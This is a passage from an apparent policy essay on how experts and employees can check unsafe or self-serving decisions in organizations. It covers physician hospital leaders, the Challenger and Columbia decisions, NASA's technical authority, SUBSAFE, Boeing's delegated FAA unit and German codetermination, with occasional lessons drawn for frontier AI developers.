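The reform mainly displaced doctors with no management training. The share of hospital heads who had studied management but not medicine rose by more than 20 percentage points, and the share who were doctors with management training rose by nearly 15. Most of the improvement came at hospitals whose new heads had management training, and whether those heads were also doctors made no detectable difference. Muñoz and Otero caution that the training may not be the cause, because better managers may be more likely to seek it.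 The result is still some evidence against putting experts in charge solely because of their expertise, though it is weaker evidence against giving them a seat on a board, where other directors can supply the management skills.

Chief executives may also matter less than either side of this debate assumes. In *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, Janke, Propper and Sadun studied the heads of English public hospitals and found little evidence that they affected clinical results or other measures of hospital production. If they are right, a correlation between physician chiefs and good hospitals probably reflects which hospitals appoint physicians.

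In October 2012, Medicare began cutting payments to hospitals where too many patients with pneumonia, heart failure or a heart attack had to be readmitted. In *Profit Pressures in Nonprofit Care*, Glenn (2026) used this change to study how experts respond to money. The study compared 62 nonprofit hospitals that always had a physician among their executives with about 240 that never did, giving more weight to those whose earlier trends were similar. Readmissions fell in both groups, but by about 0.3 percentage points more at the hospitals without physician executives, against an average rate of 21%. The gap was about 0.6 points where physicians made up more than a fifth of the executive team. Differences in death rates were too uncertain to interpret, as were the results for chief executives alone.

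Glenn argues that physicians give more weight to patients and less to profit, so they had less reason to change course when Medicare tied payment to quality. Nonprofit hospitals without physician executives responded much as for-profit hospitals did, which fits this explanation. Hospitals with physician executives were slower to do something useful, which could be seen as a failing. But resisting pressure to be selective about patients might be a virtue, and earlier research attributes around 40% of the national fall in readmissions to such selection. However, Glenn found no sign that changes in the mix of patients explained the gap between the two groups. The hospitals with physician executives were also about twice as large, so the comparison depends on the weighting having made the groups alike.

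Someone who worries that profit will crowd out safety has a reason to give a vote to an expert who responds weakly to financial incentives, even though that trait makes the expert a poor agent for an owner who wants profit.

### What the board does with its experts

How a board spends its time may matter more than who sits on it. Tsai, Jha, Gawande and colleagues (2015) surveyed hospitals in the United States and England about their boards and the practices of their front-line managers. Where boards paid more attention to clinical quality, managers monitored it better, and hospitals with better management provided better care. The researchers suggested training boards, managers or both at struggling hospitals (quoted in Relias Media's *better leadership management leads to better quality*). Their evidence is also correlational, and a good hospital may find it easier to have an attentive board,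 but a board can pay more attention to quality without replacing any of its members.

Both explanations may be true, because a physician may be the person who gets quality onto the agenda. Jiang and colleagues asked the chief executives of American hospitals about their boards' quality committees and compared the answers with results at 490 hospitals. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, death rates for three common conditions averaged 5.6% where the committee included the chief medical officer or an equivalent executive, and 7.3% elsewhere. Where the committee included other medical staff, hospitals followed recommended care more often but did not have fewer deaths. A chief medical officer has authority over clinical work as well as medical knowledge, and that authority may explain part of the difference. Hospitals that set up such committees carefully may also have fewer deaths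 because they do other things well.

A physician may achieve little on a board focused mainly on other matters. In an earlier study of 22 NHS organizations, Veronesi and Keasey found that clinicians' effectiveness on boards varied widely, especially where financial priorities dominated the discussion.

### Physicians with a stake in the decision

Physicians on hospital boards often have conflicts of interest. A surgeon may own part of a clinic that competes with the hospital for patients. An anaesthetist's practice may sell services to the hospital under a contract that the board has to renew. Both can leave the room when the board discusses the clinic or the contract. Recusal is less effective for a physician employed by the hospital, because she depends on its executives much as a researcher-director would depend on her own employer's.

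Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025), in *Control Without Ownership*, compared the boards of 21 large nonprofit hospital systems with those of 14 publicly traded for-profit systems. The nonprofit boards had an average of 1.2 members who were employees but not executives, most of them physicians, while the for-profit boards had none. The nonprofit boards also averaged 1.7 members who did not work for the system but had some other conflict of interest, compared with 0.5 at the for-profits. The researchers suggest that nonprofit boards may have more need of what medical staff know, or that employees may gain influence where there are no shareholders to resist them.

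In the same data, only 39% of the nonprofits' outside directors had worked in health care, compared with 61% at the for-profits. Directors without this background have more to learn from the physicians on their boards, but they are also less able to tell when a physician's advice serves the physician's own interests.

Evidence that doctors on boards cause harm is patchy. Addicott's study of five English cancer networks found that some doctors on the boards put the interests of their own specialty first. At American nonprofit hospitals, Brickley, Van Horn and Wedig found that physician directors reduced public donations. However, De Andrade Costa followed 281 California hospitals from 1997 to 2010 and found that for-profit hospitals with more doctors on their boards provided more care that nobody paid for. On a board of ten, replacing one member with a doctor was associated with a 19% increase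 in such care. This is some evidence against the idea that these doctors used their seats to enrich the hospital or themselves.

Experts can also favour their profession without gaining personally. German state health ministers have great power over the size and funding of hospitals, and Pilny and Roesel (2020) found that ministers who had trained as physicians increased both. Under these ministers, hospitals hired more doctors but treated few additional patients, productivity grew more slowly, and hospital doctors tended to become more satisfied with their jobs. A declaration of financial interests would not have revealed this bias, because it did not depend on ministers owning anything. AI researchers with a say over budgets could similarly favour more research, and more computing power for it, because they sincerely believe in its value.

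### Limits on owners and paid insiders

Some American rules restrict these interests directly. A physician who owns part of a hospital profits from the patients she refers to it, and might send lucrative cases there and costly ones elsewhere. Federal law generally forbids physicians to refer Medicare patients for hospital services to a business in which they have a financial interest, but it long exempted physicians who owned a share in a whole hospital. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 limited this exemption to hospitals that had physician owners and a Medicare agreement by the end of that year, and restricted those hospitals' expansion.

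The fear behind this law has limited support. In *Access, quality, and costs of care at physician owned hospitals* (2015), Blumenthal, Orav and colleagues compared physician-owned hospitals with others. They concluded that physician-owned hospitals may treat slightly healthier patients but do not seem to systematically select more profitable patients or provide lower-value care. The comparison covers established hospitals, though, and may not hold for those the law kept from opening.

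Some rules for charities instead limit how many insiders may sit on the board. In California, section 5227 of the Corporations Code allows no more than 49% of the directors of a nonprofit public benefit corporation, the category that covers charitable hospitals, to be "interested persons". These are people the organization has paid within the past year for work other than serving as a director, and their close relatives. On a board of fifteen, up to seven members could therefore be employees. According to Lewellen and colleagues, most states have no such requirement.

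Federal tax law sets no such percentage. It bars a charity's earnings from benefiting private individuals. A 1969 Internal Revenue Service ruling, which still shapes how the agency treats hospitals, counted control by a board of independent civic leaders among the signs that a hospital serves its community. A hospital can put physicians on its board under these rules, but it risks its tax exemption if they run it for their own profit.

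California's cap lets hospitals draw on insiders' knowledge while giving outsiders a majority on the board. It probably constrains few hospitals, since only about a fifth of the directors in the nonprofit systems that Lewellen and colleagues studied were not independent. It also misses some conflicts of interest because it defines insiders by pay. A surgeon in private practice who treats her patients at the hospital may not be paid by it, and so may count as an outsider even when the board votes on whether to build operating rooms she would use.

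## Can engineers inside an organization stop an unsafe decision?

Hospital statistics can show whether organizations with experts on their boards do better on average, but not what happens when an expert objects to a particular plan. Accident investigations can show this, because investigators question the people involved and publish their answers. But they mostly cover cases where objections failed to prevent an accident, since commissions aren't appointed to study launches that engineers rightly delayed.

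### The night before Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to postpone the launch of Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster, and a failed seal could destroy the shuttle. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and on that flight hot gas had leaked past the first of a joint's two seals and left black soot between them.

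The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* uses testimony to reconstruct the evening before the launch. In a telephone conference with NASA, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, advised against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. According to the engineer Roger Boisjoly, nobody in the room at Thiokol spoke in favour of launching. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, resisted, and one of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He also objected that the shuttle might have to wait until April.

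The managers had reason to question the objection, because Boisjoly couldn't quantify the danger when they asked him to, and soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Still, Hardy added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's own program manager, Joe Kilminster, declined to recommend a launch, so at that point the objection had worked.

Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said the company had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with photographs and a sketch, and gave up when they saw they weren't getting through. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided to recommend the launch without polling the engineers, and Kilminster read the new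 recommendation to NASA. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody replied. The next morning, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

Thiokol as a company had something close to stop authority that night, but its managers decided its position. The engineers had only a right to be consulted. Boisjoly accepted this, and told the commission that he would never deny managers the right to hear an engineer's view and then decide for themselves.

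The engineers also had no way to bypass the managers who had rejected their advice. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the conference. NASA's managers told him it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice. That night Mulloy spoke to the head of the shuttle program, Arnold Aldrich, about bad weather in the booster recovery area. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered the matter settled at his level. Four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, later said they had not known of Thiokol's objection.

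Nobody is known to have threatened the engineers or Lund. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position to accommodate a major customer. Lund described a subtler pressure. He said that in ordinary reviews Thiokol had to prove its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he slipped into trying to prove they would fail, which he could not do. He noticed the reversal only days later. Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Both men had reason to defend their conduct, but Boisjoly, who had opposed the launch, also felt that NASA was asking the engineers to prove the danger.

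### NASA's independent technical authority

The commission that investigated the Challenger accident recommended a safety office independent of NASA's programs. NASA opened one at headquarters in 1986, but safety staff at its field centers still got most of their funding from the programs they checked. The General Accounting Office, which audits agencies for Congress, criticized this arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it.

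In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but program managers refused. Without the pictures, the engineers could not show that the shuttle was in danger. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) says the burden of proof was reversed, because an organization that runs dangerous operations should have to prove them safe.

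NASA officials had assured the board that any employee could halt an operation at the slightest sign of trouble. But the board found that safety staff had been largely silent during the flight and that managers sometimes disregarded calls for a "time out". The shuttle program had also granted exceptions to its own technical requirements for more than 3,200 critical items, and more than a third of those exceptions had gone unreviewed for ten years. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, said the program "should not be deciding its own margins", as Warwick reported in the aviation press.

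The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the engineering standards, grant all exceptions to them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The power to define anomalies might have mattered before both accidents. Aldrich told the Rogers Commission that the booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the system that tracked anomalies from flight to flight never included it. Before Columbia, managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue.

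SpaceNews reported that NASA's Administrator, Sean O'Keefe, described an independent technical authority as one of the Columbia accident board's most difficult organizational recommendations. He hired a retired rear admiral to help carry it out. NASA's chief engineer, Rex Geveden, delegated his authority to individual experts through personal warrants. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) counted 44 such delegations by May of that year. NASA paid for the experts' warrant work from a common pool rather than from program budgets. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder ranked equal to a program manager.

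In 2006, a new Administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority from these individuals into the engineering departments of NASA's centers. Under his arrangement, the technical authority certifies that the requirements are good enough for safe flight, the program manager certifies that the program has met them, and the safety office checks the manager's compliance. These departments already had engineers working on the projects, but their authority is exercised through the center directors, who share responsibility for making those projects succeed.

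NASA kept funding for its technical authorities separate from project funding. The principle is that projects do not check their own work, and the authorities' powers include approving exceptions to their requirements and sitting on the boards that control a project's changes (NASA, 2013). According to NASA's slides on the system, a lead safety engineer paid by a project can support the process but does not hold technical authority.

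NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), a record of an internal review, shows that the agency considered narrowing the scope of technical authority in 2018 but kept it after hearing comments. NASA also kept independent funding, but ordered its chief financial officer to determine the minimum that needed such funding and to look for gaps. Its leaders were evidently unsure that funding was always independent, as the rule required.

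NASA also created a formal dissent procedure, because some objections had never reached the people who should have heard them. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, a dispute between a technical authority and a program manager moves up both chains of command, one level at a time, until the two sides agree or the Administrator decides. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* encourage people to record the resolution in a memo, since writing a disagreement down tends to clarify it. Under this procedure, Mulloy could not have kept an unresolved disagreement at his own level. But the objector still has to persist before increasingly senior people, and the last of them, the Administrator, is also responsible for NASA's schedule and budget.

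Under the current rules, a program can accept a safety risk only if the technical authorities formally agree. When the risk is to people's lives, those who would bear it or their representatives must also agree. NASA (2023) still holds the program manager ultimately responsible for safety, and encourages faster decisions and fewer requirements wherever the technical authorities agree.

The system did not prevent pressure on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024. The capsule lost some of its ability to maneuver as it approached the International Space Station but recovered before docking. In February 2026, NASA admitted that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. The Administrator, Jared Isaacman, said NASA should have declared a serious mishap from the start and blamed the failure partly on internal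 pressure to keep Boeing on board, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and NASA eventually brought the capsule home empty, although Boeing had said it was confident the capsule could carry the crew. Independent funding protects engineers from a program manager, but less so when the whole agency wants the program to succeed.

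### SUBSAFE

The Columbia board took much of its design from the US Navy. On April 10, 1963, the submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress that the Navy thinks a pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. During the submarine's last stay in a shipyard, workers had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints, on the condition that testing did not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints may have been defective, but Thresher went back to sea.

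The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months. The program covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let the submarine surface after flooding. Three separate offices share responsibility for them. A program manager builds or repairs the submarine and manages cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the requirements and approves any exceptions, and a safety and quality office audits the work.

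When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official. The other two offices must agree, and their representatives must be in the room. Any participant who sees a problem can stop the certification until it is resolved, and the certifying official must confirm that everyone agrees and discuss any dissent. After the trials, the Navy conducts another review before it lets the submarine operate without restrictions.

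SUBSAFE also requires workers to prove their work with signed records of materials, welds, inspections and tests. Without these records, the Navy will not certify the submarine, however good the work may be. An engineer who finds that the record for a weld is missing therefore doesn't have to show that the weld will fail. Thiokol's engineers had no comparable rule to cite, because NASA's launch criteria did not set a minimum temperature for the joints.

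In SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, everyone who has to agree to a decision works for the Navy. But program managers do not control the technical authority's funding, and the Columbia board judged SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure. The board also noted safeguards at Naval Reactors, which is in charge of the Navy's nuclear propulsion. Its director serves at least eight years, and if nobody voices a minority opinion, managers are responsible for examining the proposal critically themselves.

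By Sullivan's count, the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it has lost only one at sea, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and did not have SUBSAFE certification. Part of the improvement must come from better designs, materials and training, and the comparison doesn't show how much is due to the right to stop certification. Accidents were also rare enough before 1963 that a few decades of good luck would make any program look effective.

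The Navy has had to fix SUBSAFE as well. When it reviewed the program in the mid-1980s, it found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals. It set up the present safety and quality office in 1985 to strengthen checks. SUBSAFE also relies on records, and the right to stop a certification is of little use if those records are false. At a foundry in Tacoma, the metallurgist Elaine Thomas faked strength tests of steel for Navy submarines for decades, until a colleague noticed in 2017.

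The Columbia board also pointed to an outside checker, the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center that examines rockets for the Air Force and writes a formal letter when it has verified that one is ready. The board reports a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this check and 14.6% for commercial ones. The figures come from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum, and the two groups of rockets may have differed in other ways. The example still suggests that outsiders can judge complicated hardware if they have enough engineers and follow the work from design to launch.

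### Boeing employees who act for the government

Engineers at Boeing can hold a stronger right than Thiokol's engineers had. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must confirm that a new aircraft design meets safety rules, but it lacks the staff to check every calculation. American law lets it delegate much of the checking to qualified people in the industry. At Boeing, several hundred to well over a thousand employees at a time have done this work, in a company unit that acts on the FAA's behalf.

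Boeing applies for approval of a design, and the FAA decides which rules it must meet. Boeing then writes plans for showing, by tests or analysis, that each system complies. The FAA chooses which plans to review itself and leaves the rest to Boeing's unit. For a delegated plan, Boeing's design engineers produce the evidence, and a member of the unit decides, as an FAA engineer would, whether it satisfies the rule. The FAA relies on these findings when it certifies the aircraft.

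A unit member who refuses to make a finding can therefore hold up a product. But Boeing pays the member, and the FAA gave up some control over who the members were. For decades the FAA had appointed company engineers individually and dealt with them directly. Under the system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose the members and managed the unit, while the FAA supervised the unit as a whole.

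Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The FAA had delegated a growing share of the aircraft's certification to a unit within Boeing. That unit handled 28 of 87 certification plans early in the project and 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to a 2020 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general.

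In September 2020, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee reported that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. At least four unit members knew about the test, and none told the FAA. Another knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work, and did not tell the FAA either. These employees had the authority to refuse and a direct duty to the FAA. They may not have recognized the danger, since Boeing's analyses assumed that pilots would react within a few seconds. The committee's staff also blamed conflicted loyalties.

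A 2016 internal Boeing survey, which the investigators obtained, supports that explanation. Of the unit members who answered, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey recorded perceptions, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Even so, pressure was common enough that the FAA could not assume a signature reflected an independent judgement.

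Employing engineers outside the company did not fully solve the problem. The House staff described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's engineers after Boeing objected, including one about protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. The FAA engineers depended on a regulator that wanted a good relationship with Boeing, much as Thiokol's engineers depended on a company that wanted a good relationship with NASA.

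Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Unit members are still on the company's payroll, but the FAA now approves new members individually and assigns them advisers from its own staff. A supervisor who interferes with a unit member's work on large passenger aircraft can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers must also give the FAA more information about systems that control an aircraft without a pilot's command.

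The law also called for a panel of experts, which reported in February 2024. By then Boeing had reorganized the unit's management. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but found that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and in the rankings that determine who is laid off first. Managers can use such rankings to punish an engineer without giving a reason. Laws that protect employees who report wrongdoing apply only after the retaliation, when the engineer may struggle to prove the motive.

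In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that in one case a Boeing employee pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The proposal shows that the FAA was willing to enforce the new ban on interference, but the proposed fines were a small fraction of the price of one aircraft.

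Later that month, the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA had taken over this task after the crashes and later quality problems with the 787. By 2026, Boeing employees were again certifying aircraft for the government, under closer supervision, but Boeing still controlled their careers.

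### Does it matter who chooses the safety committee?

Most evidence on engineers with the authority to stop unsafe decisions comes from single organizations. Broader comparisons are possible among ordinary workplaces, many of which have committees where employees and managers discuss safety. These committees usually only advise, and they deal with injuries at work rather than product safety, but comparing them does show whether the way an employer selects members could matter.

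In *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (1995), Reilly, Paci and Holl used a 1990 survey to compare injury rates at British manufacturing sites. Sites where unions appointed all the employee members of a joint safety committee had on average 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than sites where management alone dealt with safety. A union appointee may speak more freely than a manager's appointee, and can turn to the union if the manager retaliates. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who appoints the members, because a union that can fill every employee seat is also strong enough to press for safety in other ways.

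Later researchers disagreed about how strong a conclusion the data supported. Fenn and Ashby (2004) used a 1998 survey and found more reported injuries and illnesses where more employees belonged to unions or where a safety committee existed. This could be because dangerous workplaces have more reason to set up committees, or because a good committee encourages people to report injuries they would otherwise hide. Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2007) re-examined the 1990 data, criticized parts of the original analysis, and broadly supported its conclusion that employees are safer with union-backed representation than with management acting alone. On balance, the evidence suggests that committees protect employees better when managers do not choose the members, but it does not establish how much better.

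Swedish safety representatives have a right that British committees lack. If work poses an immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health and the employer does not fix it, a safety representative can order the work to stop until a government inspector decides. The law exempts the representative from liability for the cost of the stoppage. The employer cannot lift the order itself and has to make its case to the inspector while the work is stopped.

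### What makes a halt hold

The cases differ in whom the engineer reports to, who pays, who has to prove what, and who can override a refusal.

| Arrangement | Reports to and paid by | Who had to prove their case | Who could override a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thiokol's engineers, 1986 | The company's managers | In practice, the engineers | The same managers |
| Shuttle safety staff, 2003 | Largely dependent on the program's money | In practice, the objectors | Program managers |
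| NASA's technical authorities, today | Their own chain of command, with separate funds | The program | Higher officials, up to the Administrator |
| SUBSAFE's technical authority | Its own office, with separate funds | The program manager, with signed records | Nobody in the program |
| Boeing's unit members | Managers of a unit inside Boeing, paid by Boeing | Boeing | Formally the FAA, though managers can apply pressure |

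These features tend to occur together, so the cases cannot show how much each contributes, but they do show that one alone is not enough. Boeing had to prove to its unit members that its designs complied, but it also set their pay, so a member who asked for more proof took a personal risk. NASA's technical authorities had separate funding, yet the agency's hopes for Starliner still influenced its engineering.

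Of the four, the burden of proof is probably the easiest to change and to lose. Thiokol and NASA both normally required proof of safety, but under pressure both reversed the requirement without announcing it. SUBSAFE makes such a reversal harder by settling in advance which records count as proof. A frontier AI developer would find this difficult to copy because tests of dangerous abilities have no equally settled standard.

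Requiring proof of safety will sometimes stop a plan that would have gone well, so managers need some way to overrule an engineer who is too cautious. The harm at Thiokol came partly from how easily managers could do this. Four of them reversed the engineers' advice in half an hour, and nobody who could have cancelled the launch for the whole program heard that the engineers had objected. If the managers had needed Aldrich's signature, they would have had to tell him why the engineers objected.

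## What do works councils and elected employee directors change?

German law gives employee representatives more independence from their managers than Boeing's unit members had, because their colleagues elect them and the employer can rarely dismiss those who sit on a works council. Under this system, known as codetermination, employees can elect a works council at their workplace. In larger companies they also elect some members of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers who run the company.

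### What a works council can decide

Under the *Works Constitution Act* (2001), employees can elect a works council at any workplace that normally has at least five permanent employees with voting rights. A council forms only if someone starts the process, which three employees or a union can do by calling a meeting. Its size grows with the workforce, from one member at a workplace with 20 employees to 21 members at one with 3,000. Employees elect the council every four years by secret ballot.

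The council's rights depend on the subject, and they are strongest on working conditions.

| Right | Examples | If the two sides disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Documents the council needs for its duties; investment and production plans, in companies with more than 100 employees | A court or a conciliation committee can order the employer to provide the information |
| Consultation | New working procedures, including the use of AI; every planned dismissal | The employer decides, but a dismissal without consultation is void |
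| Consent, which the council can refuse only on listed grounds | Hiring and transfers, in companies with more than 20 employees | The employer can ask a labour court to override the refusal |
| Full codetermination | Working hours, bonus rates, technology that monitors staff | A conciliation committee decides |

The conciliation committee makes the last of these rights enforceable. The employer and the council appoint equal numbers of members and agree on an independent chair. If they can't agree, a labour court appoints one. The chair votes only to break a tie. An employer that wants to install monitoring software over the council's objection therefore has to persuade the independent chair, whereas the managers at Thiokol could decide among themselves.

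In Germany, an employer does not need the works council's consent to release a product. A works council at a frontier AI developer's Munich office could hold up software that tracked how researchers used their computers, but not the launch of a model. A launch would probably count as part of the company's production plans, which the employer must discuss with a finance committee that the council appoints. That committee can ask questions and report back to the council. The employer may withhold documents from the committee if disclosing them would put trade secrets at risk, and the law forbids the council to interfere in management by acting on its own.

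Since 2021, the act has also made it easier for councils to bring in outside experts on AI. A council normally has to show that it needs an expert, but it no longer has to do so when it must assess the introduction or use of AI. The council and the employer still have to agree on the details. The change followed a parliamentary commission's conclusion in 2020, quoted in the law firm FGvW's *Artificial Intelligence and German labor rights*, that German labour rights needed a "refresh" to keep up with AI.

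Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) notes that European law also requires a company to tell employees' representatives before it starts using a high-risk AI system at work. However, the European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

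These rules cover AI that an employer uses in its own workplace, not AI that it sells. The distinction is less clear at a frontier developer, whose staff often use its newest models at work. A council there might bring in an expert to examine an unreleased model, but only to assess how it would affect employees. The council's remit would not include other risks, such as whether the model could help a stranger attack a power grid.

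Some of the people who know most about a model could not serve on the council, because the act excludes executive staff. This group includes managers who hire and fire, as well as employees with special knowledge who regularly make, or substantially influence, decisions important to the company's development. A researcher who directs a major training run might fit that description. In doubtful cases the criteria are rank and then salary, and senior AI researchers' salaries would often favor exclusion.

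### Seats on the supervisory board

German companies with more than 500 employees generally have to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board, under the *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004). The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) raises the share to half for companies with more than 2,000 employees. Both laws exempt companies that directly and mainly pursue scientific, educational or charitable aims. A nonprofit research institute could qualify for the exemption, but a developer that sells access to its models would find it harder to qualify.

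The supervisory board hires, monitors and dismisses the company's top managers and sets their pay. It also approves major decisions such as large investments. At a company with 2,001 to 10,000 employees, the board normally has twelve members, six representing shareholders and six representing employees. Unions nominate the candidates for two of the employees' seats, and the company's own staff fill the other four.

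One of those four must belong to the executive staff, who vote among themselves on the candidates for the seat. A research director could hold it, so it is the closest German equivalent to a reserved seat for a senior technical expert. But the holder may see many questions much as top management does. If the holder sides with the shareholders, the employees lose seven votes to five.

The employees' board members cannot outvote the shareholders' members when both sides are united. A candidate for chair needs the votes of two-thirds of the board. If nobody gets them, the shareholders' members choose the chair and the employees' members choose the deputy. When a vote ends six to six, the board votes again. If the second vote is also tied, the chair gets an extra vote and the shareholders win seven to six. The board appoints top managers through a similar process, with an attempt at mediation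 before the chair can break the tie.

In practice, most supervisory boards decide unanimously. Employee members may be getting what they want before the vote, which would give them more real authority than their numbers suggest, or they may be going along with the shareholders' side. The Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* supports the second explanation, at least in part, arguing that employees' representatives often defer to the shareholders' side because they know workers gain when the company does well.

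### Dismissal and confidentiality

Section 15 of the Dismissal Protection Act (*Kündigungsschutzgesetz*, 1969) forbids employers from dismissing a works council member during the term of office or for a year afterwards. The main exception is conduct serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. An employer can also dismiss a member if it closes the workplace, or if it closes the member's department and cannot place them elsewhere.

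During a council member's term, section 103 of the Works Constitution Act also requires the employer to get the council's consent before dismissing them, even when it believes it has serious grounds. If the council refuses, the employer must persuade a labour court to override the refusal. Without this rule, an employer could force a member out with an invalid dismissal and argue about it later. Councils usually refuse consent, according to the law firm Loschelder (2023). The employer also needs the council's consent, or a court's approval, to transfer a member against their will to a job that would make them lose their seat.

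These rules apply before the employer acts, unlike the laws that protect Boeing's engineers from retaliation. The protection is weaker against subtler penalties. The act forbids employers to disadvantage council members in their careers, but a member who is given duller projects still has to show that serving on the council was the reason.

Employees who are only trying to set up a council have weaker protection. Since 2021, those who make a certified declaration that they intend to found one have been protected for up to three months against dismissal for reasons of character or conduct, except serious misconduct. In August 2025, the Munich Regional Labour Court ruled that this protection does not apply during an employee's first six months in the job, according to the legal news service Mondaq. A fast-growing AI company would have many employees who are still in their first six months.

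Employee members of the supervisory board also have less protection. Employers may not disadvantage them for holding that office, but section 15 does not cover them unless they also sit on the works council, as many do. For the others, the gap is serious, because under the 1976 act a member who holds a seat as an employee loses it on leaving the company.

In return for access, representatives must keep secrets. Works council members may not reveal business secrets they learn through their office and the employer has expressly declared confidential, even after they leave the council. They may discuss them with one another and with the employee members of the supervisory board, who have a similar duty under German company law. A council member who saw a worrying confidential report could take it to someone with a vote on the board, but could not show it to the colleagues who elected them.

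The duty gives managers less reason to hide plans from representatives. It also makes it harder for voters to tell whether a representative challenged a bad decision or accepted it quietly.

### What the economic studies found

The classic objection to codetermination is that it discourages investors. Jensen and Meckling argued in 1979 that employees who share control would use it to raise their own pay once the company had bought new equipment. Investors would foresee this and invest less, leaving everyone worse off.

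A German reform made it possible to test this prediction. Until August 1994, stock corporations of any size had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board, unless a single family owned the company. The reform abolished the requirement for new corporations with up to 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared corporations founded shortly before and after the cutoff. Because the reform was a last-minute political compromise, the two groups should otherwise have been much alike.

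The corporations with employee directors did not pay measurably more. Jäger and colleagues estimated a wage premium of 0.4% to 2.3% and could rule out one above 4%. Employees' share of the company's income did not rise either. Value added per worker was 2% to 8% higher, and the companies had more buildings and machinery, the opposite of what Jensen and Meckling predicted. One summary of the research puts the long-term difference in capital at 40% to 50%, which is surprisingly large given that employees gained only a minority of seats.

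Finland introduced a weaker right in 1991. In firms with at least 150 employees, staff could negotiate some form of representation in management. If the talks failed, they could claim a fifth of the seats on the board or another management body, whichever the firm chose. Most firms and their employees agreed on an advisory council. Even employee representatives who sat on a board had no say in choosing managers or setting their pay. The reform is therefore close to a test of what happens when employees are informed and consulted but have almost no power to decide.

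*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) compared firms above and below the threshold before and after the law took effect. Labour productivity rose by about 7% more in the larger firms, although the plausible range is from less than 1% to about 14%. During the severe recession of the early 1990s, the yearly share of employees who lost their jobs and did not move straight to another fell by about 2 percentage points, or 14%. The study found no clear change in how often people quit or in sick leave.

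If the productivity estimate is right, employees' knowledge can be useful to a company even when they cannot outvote anyone. This fits the theory that people share information freely when their interests are close to the listener's. Finnish employees and managers both wanted their firms to survive a recession. A researcher who wants to delay a profitable launch has interests further from management's, so the finding may not apply.

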